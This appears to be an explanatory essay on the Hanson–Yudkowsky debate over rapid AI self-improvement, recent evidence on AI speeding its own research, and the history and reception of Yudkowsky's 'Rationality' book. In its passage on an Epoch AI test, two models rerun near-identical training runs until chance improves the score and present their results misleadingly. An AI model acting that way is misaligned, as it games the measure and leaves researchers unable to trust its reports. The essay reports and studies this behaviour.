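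In September 2013, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that he agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually if it arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible. He argued that clever adults don't keep getting cleverer, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that processes that feed on themselves eventually level off.

A reader answered that people have no good way to modify their brains, while a program with access to its own code has a good way to modify itself. He added that the process might plateau far above the human level. Other readers insisted that people do make themselves smarter, using pencil and paper, computers and better study habits. Their reply is weaker, because it describes the slow kind of improvement that Hanson thought would continue.

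In a 2014 post, written after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson said he still couldn't see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could become better at innovation than everybody else put together. He thought "intelligence" just meant being good at many mental tasks with the help of many separate mental tools, so there was no single place to improve it. He compared the scenario to what someone in the year 1000 might picture after hearing that industry was coming and involved iron: a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes him describing the same scenario again, with a small team finding one big innovation.

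### Who has been right so far?

The LessWrong retrospective covers predictions that the following 15 years tested, and concludes that Hanson did a little better. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and, so far, about designed AI coming before emulation. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge, that improvements would spread from one system to another, and that computing power would matter a great deal.

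Yudkowsky has been most clearly wrong about computing power. The retrospective dates the modern boom to AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition system that ran on graphics chips, which let its makers train a much larger network. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky has since said that the field needs so much computing because of its researchers' limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. That may be true, but he had been predicting what researchers would find, and they didn't find a way to run a human-level mind on a desktop computer.

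Hanson also looks right about competition, since the leading models come from several companies rather than a lone team. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with Google close behind. In cybersecurity, the best models that anyone can download scored about as well as the leading private ones had six or seven months earlier. However, a public ranking leaves out the models that companies haven't released.

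The argument about insights and content is harder to judge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data. This supports Hanson's claim that machines would need what civilisation has accumulated. But he was badly wrong to expect that people would have to enter much of it by hand, and that AIs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. Pachocki's description also doesn't fit Hanson's 2014 claim that there is no single place to improve intelligence, since better training of one predictor helps with a very wide range of tasks.

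Yudkowsky has claimed both points for his side. He said in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go without studying human games, had discarded centuries of human knowledge and played better as a result. But Go is a small, closed domain, and the systems that write, program and do science learned from enormous amounts of human text. He has also said that GPT-3 showed a simple design working across many fields, as he had argued against Hanson. The retrospective found no clear statement of this prediction in the book.

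Nobody has emulated a human brain. The retrospective gives Yudkowsky only a little credit for this, because both men had said they were very uncertain about timing. The lack of emulations weakens Hanson's view of the future more than his case against foom, which never depended on emulation.

Yudkowsky's main prediction was about what happens after an AI can do most of its own research, so this evidence of a close race before then doesn't refute it. But it does weaken one of his reasons for the prediction, because he expected improvements to stay with the system that made them, and they have spread instead.

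### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI progress has become faster. The research group METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 commentary on the group's figures, that length was doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with 7 months in METR's older estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up on three of four measures, around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

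Whether AI caused any of this is what matters for the debate. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which Tom Davidson (2026) examined for the research organisation Forethought in *Updates from METR report*. Progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, though its computing power for training was not growing any faster, and METR guessed that AI was the main reason.

Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Together they amount to Yudkowsky's question about k, with the supply of computing power held fixed. Davidson now thinks all three steps are stronger than he once did, especially the first. He is least confident in the second because researchers need computers for their experiments, and extra ideas may be of little use if they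 can't be tested. Häggström had much the same worry. Davidson concludes that "it could still go either way."

Reasoning training may explain Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Perhaps each company got a single boost from reasoning training, with Anthropic getting it later. If so, Anthropic's doubling is poor evidence that AI is improving itself.

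OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training, show a larger jump in the pace of improvement. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

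This looks like what Yudkowsky predicted, but there are good reasons for caution. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and got the gains from two years of ordinary human research at once. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The jump also doesn't show up in two broader indexes of capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the mismatch, METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

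*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method and gave each 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time. The target was to match the gain from a recent human method that neither had seen. Sol got 15% of that gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 got no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and both presented their results misleadingly.

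Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still fell short. So AI can speed up a company's research while being poor at inventing new methods by itself. That is closer to Engelbart's plan, in which people and their tools improve together, than to a machine redesigning itself alone. Owen and Bye also stress how fast the models are improving, so the result may not hold for long.

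If AI does take over the research, a small lead could become much more important. A six-month lead is modest at today's speed, but if research went ten times faster, the leading company would make five years' worth of progress in that time. Hanson would expect its rivals to speed up too, and its ideas to leak or be sold. Yudkowsky would expect the leader's AI to be too far ahead to catch before any of that happened.

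## What was Rationality: From AI to Zombies for, and did it find its readers?

Before 2015, a newcomer who wanted to read Yudkowsky's Sequences had to navigate hundreds of linked blog posts. Reading them by date didn't help much, because he had edited some early posts to refer to later ones. A fan had made an ebook of everything Yudkowsky blogged from 2006 to 2010. When the official version came out, one reader recalled mistaking the fan edition for the Sequences and realizing it only because the ebook contained just one side of the argument with Hanson.

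Rob Bensinger turned the blog essays into a book that people could read from front to back. He chose 333 of them, sorted them into 26 sequences lettered A to Z, and added five older pieces from Yudkowsky's personal website. In his *Announcement*, he said he had included 58 posts that had never belonged to a sequence and dropped 105 others. He cut heavily from the material on quantum physics, metaethics (the study of what moral claims are about) and "Fun Theory", a series about what would make a distant future worth living in. Bensinger also wrote six introductions, and Yudkowsky wrote a short preface. The book was about 600,000 words long, roughly the length of *War and Peace*.

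The sequences make up six parts:

- *Map and Territory* asks what a belief is and why some beliefs work better than others. The "map" is the picture of the world in your head, and the "territory" is the world.
- *How to Actually Change Your Mind* is about the ways people defend what they already think, and how to stop.
- *The Machine in the Ghost* covers evolution, brains and concepts, and treats the human mind as one of many possible kinds.
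- *Mere Reality* is about physics, consciousness, and what science can and can't do for one person's reasoning.
- *Mere Goodness* asks where values come from, and when to trust a gut feeling over a simple rule.
- *Becoming Stronger* starts with Yudkowsky's account of his own biggest mistakes and ends with advice on teaching rationality in groups.

### From a smudged map to a superintelligence

Most of the book isn't about AI, but one line of argument runs through it and ends there. The economist James Miller, in *Rifts in Rationality*, follows it from start to finish. (Miller had contributed to the foom debate, and he disclosed that he had given MIRI money.)

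People often treat evidence against a belief as support for it, like a sea captain who sights an island missing from his map, decides that a smudge on the map must be the island, and trusts the map more when he should trust it less. Experts make reasoning errors too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting conference how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

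Yudkowsky traces such errors to evolution. Human brains developed in small bands where doubting the tribe could get you killed, so they are often better at showing loyalty than at finding the truth. Evolution also shaped human values, without any plan, so they reflect the particular history of our species.

People find this hard to see because they mistake features of their own minds for features of the world. Being puzzled by consciousness is a fact about the person who is puzzled, but it's easy to conclude that consciousness is mysterious in itself. People make the same mistake when they assume that any clever mind would notice that cruelty is bad, because it seems so plain to them. A machine with a different origin could calculate the same value of π as we do and still have no reason to care about what we care about.

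Yudkowsky also makes the point with a fable about creatures who care only about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They can't explain what makes a size correct, but the reader can work out that the correct sizes are prime numbers. Some of them assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine would build correct heaps too. The book's cover shows a pile of stones, which readers in the release thread counted as either nine or ten. Neither number is prime, and the first commenter had already called the cover incorrect for that reason.

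In the last step, Miller asks readers to imagine a superintelligence that can rearrange every molecule on Earth. Very few arrangements would leave anyone alive, so a machine with a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly destroy everything people value. This is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody would choose an AI's goal at random. The earlier steps show that an intelligent machine won't automatically have good values, but not how close developers could get to giving it good values if they tried. Yudkowsky therefore also needs the claim that value is fragile, meaning that a goal that is only slightly wrong could be almost as bad as a random one.

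Miller raises objections of his own. He suggests that engineers might not match the human brain for a thousand years, because evolution used an enormous amount of time and material to produce it. That objection has become less plausible since he wrote. He also suggests that reason might be able to discover morality, in which case a clever enough machine would discover it. Many philosophers would agree that reason might be able to do this, but the machine would also have to care about what it found.

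### A title meant to put people off

Miller thinks Yudkowsky wrote the essays because he saw a serious threat that people weren't yet rational enough to recognise, and hoped to prepare a small group of potential supporters. Bensinger also planned the ebook for a narrow audience, readers who were interested in, or at least tolerated, "weird intellectual topics". He picked the title, which a LessWrong user had suggested, so that nobody would expect a self-help book or an academic text.

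When fans asked how they could help, Bensinger told them to concentrate on people who already liked at least two of science, philosophy and mathematics. He also had HPMoR readers in mind, since they were used to Yudkowsky's style. The ebook came out two days before HPMoR's last chapter. One LessWrong regular worried that people who had just finished 2,000 pages of Yudkowsky might not want another 1,800 right away. Bensinger agreed that it might feel overwhelming but thought it was a good moment to spread the word.

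An exchange in the release thread suggests that he had judged the audience correctly. One fan planned to send the book to all their friends. Another replied that the hard part was getting them to read it. A third had found that the most interested people were already addicted to HPMoR.

### What the first readers disliked

Yudkowsky opens his preface by saying that he did many things completely wrong. He thinks his worst mistake was explaining the theory of good reasoning without working out how people could practise it. He also regrets using grand, abstract problems as examples instead of everyday decisions, and being so rude about ideas he considered stupid.

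Bensinger's introduction comes next, and it begins with an example about balls in an urn. A commenter who liked the introduction overall found this ironic and proposed instead a university where seven students in ten are women. Watching ten students go through the main gate would give you a fair idea of the whole, but watching ten outside the physics department would not. Bensinger said he used the urn because several later essays refer back to it, but he agreed that the book should start with something more interesting.

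The most detailed criticism came from a reader who had planned to buy copies for other people but decided that giving them the book might do more harm than good. He thought the preface and introductions addressed people who already knew the blog. An essay about 15% of the way in mentions probability distributions, which the book hasn't yet explained. He wanted plainer words, fewer links, and a reading level suited to a 13-year-old, which he thought would also help busy adults. Another reader had trouble with a remark about adding up log probabilities and feared that many people would conclude they weren't educated enough for the book. Bensinger liked the idea of moving such asides into footnotes and promised a glossary for later editions.

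The book's treatment of religion was harder to fix. The same critic had a young relative who was about to start high school and liked science. Her family was so religious that it had more or less disowned a sister over an abortion, and he expected them to keep the girl away from the book and from him. Bensinger answered that the essays use religion as an obvious example of false belief so often that removing it would mean writing a new book. He said *Rationality* would work less well for believers, as it would for people who dislike mathematics. But he considered editing the second part so that an agnostic could start there and get further before meeting many of these examples.

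The critic said Yudkowsky and Bensinger were "preaching to the choir". One reply was that an accessible version already existed as a wildly popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. When someone wanted the book cut to 300 pages, Bensinger said this would take so much rewriting that a completely new handbook might be more useful.

Other readers disagreed about how much Bensinger should have edited. One was disappointed that he hadn't changed more, because friends who agreed with the arguments still complained that the examples were needlessly offensive. Another found the new version "neutered" and regretted that an example about messing around with a man's teenage daughter had become one about insulting the man.

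These complaints would be mostly fair for a book aimed at the general public, but some matter less here because Bensinger wasn't trying to reach that audience. But he did want readers like a physics student who had never heard of LessWrong, and the unexplained references would have put that student off too.

### Reviews from further away

A programmer posted *Book Review of 'Rationality'* (2015) on their blog after reading about a third of the book. The reviewer called it "monstrously long and complicated" and recommended it to people who have found a blog and read all its old posts in one sitting, or who enjoyed the footnotes in *Infinite Jest*.

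Thirteen days later the reviewer had finished the book and wrote a second *Book Review of 'Rationality'*, on parts 3 to 6. The reviewer now found the book more fascinating, and couldn't stop thinking about the subject because they didn't quite agree with Yudkowsky and couldn't say precisely why. The reviewer also dropped an earlier complaint that Yudkowsky overrates rationality, reasoning that nobody can overrate it if it means making the correct decision every time. That's a good point, but a reader can accept this definition and still doubt that Yudkowsky's methods lead to correct decisions.

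Miller thought the material could teach people to think better in general, and he doubted that schools do this beyond the basics. He wouldn't give the book to a class, though, because it was too complex for all but the most advanced pupils and its passages on religion might get a teacher into trouble. He also noted that many of the ideas come from economics, psychology and decision theory rather than from Yudkowsky.

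Philosophers have objected to the book's argument about the zombies of its title. A philosophical zombie would be physically identical to a person but have no consciousness. Some philosophers, most famously David Chalmers, argue that if such a creature is possible, consciousness must be something beyond physics. Yudkowsky replies that a zombie Chalmers would write the same books about consciousness, so on this view the books can't be a result of consciousness, which he finds absurd. His critics say he treats two positions as one, since you can think zombies are possible without thinking that consciousness has no effects. The mistake, if it is one, is subtle, because many philosophers believe that the first position leads to the second once you add some plausible assumptions. The objection counts more against Yudkowsky's tone than against the rest of the book, since he writes as though the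 other side had missed something obvious.

Tone still bothered a reviewer ten years later, when Collier wrote in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book was "marginally less condescending" than their earlier writing.

### Two volumes out of six

MIRI planned from the start to publish six printed volumes and six audiobooks. A company called Castify recorded the audio while Bensinger was still finishing the text, so parts of the recording are closer to the original blog posts than the ebook is. The printed volumes took longer. Readers asked for leather bindings, and one promised to spend at least $250 on printed copies, or $500 if there was an edition fine enough to give as a gift. Before MIRI's printed volumes appeared, one volunteer reformatted the whole book into about 650 large two-column pages and had a copy printed for about $12. Another group of volunteers began translating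 the book into Brazilian Portuguese.

MIRI published two printed volumes in December 2018, *Map and Territory* at $6.50 and *How to Actually Change Your Mind* at $8. *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality: From AI to Zombies"* lists changes that closely match the complaints of 2015. MIRI rewrote much of the opening sequence for new readers, put a glossary in the back of each book and spelled out the important links so that they worked on paper. It also became less strict about keeping Yudkowsky's original wording, which had been one of the most common requests.

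The other four volumes were to follow "over the coming months". In September 2026 the same promise was still on MIRI's page for Yudkowsky's series, which listed only two volumes. MIRI has probably given up on the rest, which include the parts on evolution, physics and values that contain the argument about AI. Readers who want those parts have to use the 2015 text or the audiobook.

### Did it bring people to AI safety?

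One listener returned to the release thread after finishing the audiobook to describe its effect on her. She already agreed with Yudkowsky about quantum physics and about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. But she said that hearing both mentioned repeatedly as if they were normal had led the rest of her mind to accept them. She called this the most important thing she had learned from the book. At the time, she was deciding how to do more good with her career. When someone later asked how it had gone, she said she was working in AI safety, mostly as an organiser.

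MIRI wanted this kind of result, but she acknowledged that she was partly describing the pull of a social norm, which Yudkowsky teaches his readers to resist.

MIRI's page gives no sales or download figures, so the broader evidence comes from surveys, none of which separates readers of the ebook from readers of the free blog posts. LessWrong's wiki describes Yudkowsky's book as a long introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI, CFAR and much of effective altruism, but people could get the same ideas from the blog alone.

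The most useful survey is one that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, ran in late 2020. The funder invited people whose careers it expected to do a lot of good, mostly in longtermist work, which aims to protect the far future. The 217 who answered rated 34 organisations, authors and discussion groups by how much each had helped them. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, found that seven influences did well on almost every measure, including Yudkowsky's writing, Bostrom's books and papers, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. LessWrong, which respondents rated separately, matched them on only some measures.

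This is much better evidence than Muehlhauser's tally of first contacts, because it came from outside MIRI and compared Yudkowsky with many alternatives. Rose thinks most of the effects it recorded date from 2015 to 2018, the ebook's first years. But like the tally, it covers only people who stayed. Even among them, groups and writings connected with the rationalist community drew negative responses more often than others did.

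Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023 with about 350 people. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), a fundraising appeal by LessWrong's operator, quotes some of the results. When asked to pick the four things that had mattered most to them, about 45 people (roughly one in eight) chose Yudkowsky's writing, about 40 chose the rest of LessWrong, and 125 chose 80,000 Hours.

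In the effective altruism movement's 2018 survey of its members, 26% of those who favoured work on AI and the long-term future had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, compared with 12% of all respondents. A large share of the movement's members interested in AI therefore came through LessWrong. This doesn't show that the essays made them interested, since people who already worried about AI had a good reason to be on the site.

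LessWrong was the first contact for 39% of respondents in 2014 and for less than 10% in 2024. Its share fell partly because the movement grew and found other ways to recruit, so the number of people arriving through LessWrong may not have fallen nearly as much. Still, if the ebook had brought in many new people, it should have left some trace. In 2024, 111 people said that a book had introduced them to effective altruism. The titles they named most often included HPMoR, with about five mentions, but not *Rationality*.

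Yudkowsky's newer writing makes the later figures harder to interpret. In April 2022 he posted a bleak essay on LessWrong saying that MIRI expected to fail. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* quotes the researcher John Wentworth as saying he wouldn't be surprised if most of the people who took up AI alignment in the following year did so mainly because of that post. If he is right, some of the 45 people who chose Yudkowsky's writing in 2023 were thinking of a direct warning about AI rather than the essays on how to think.
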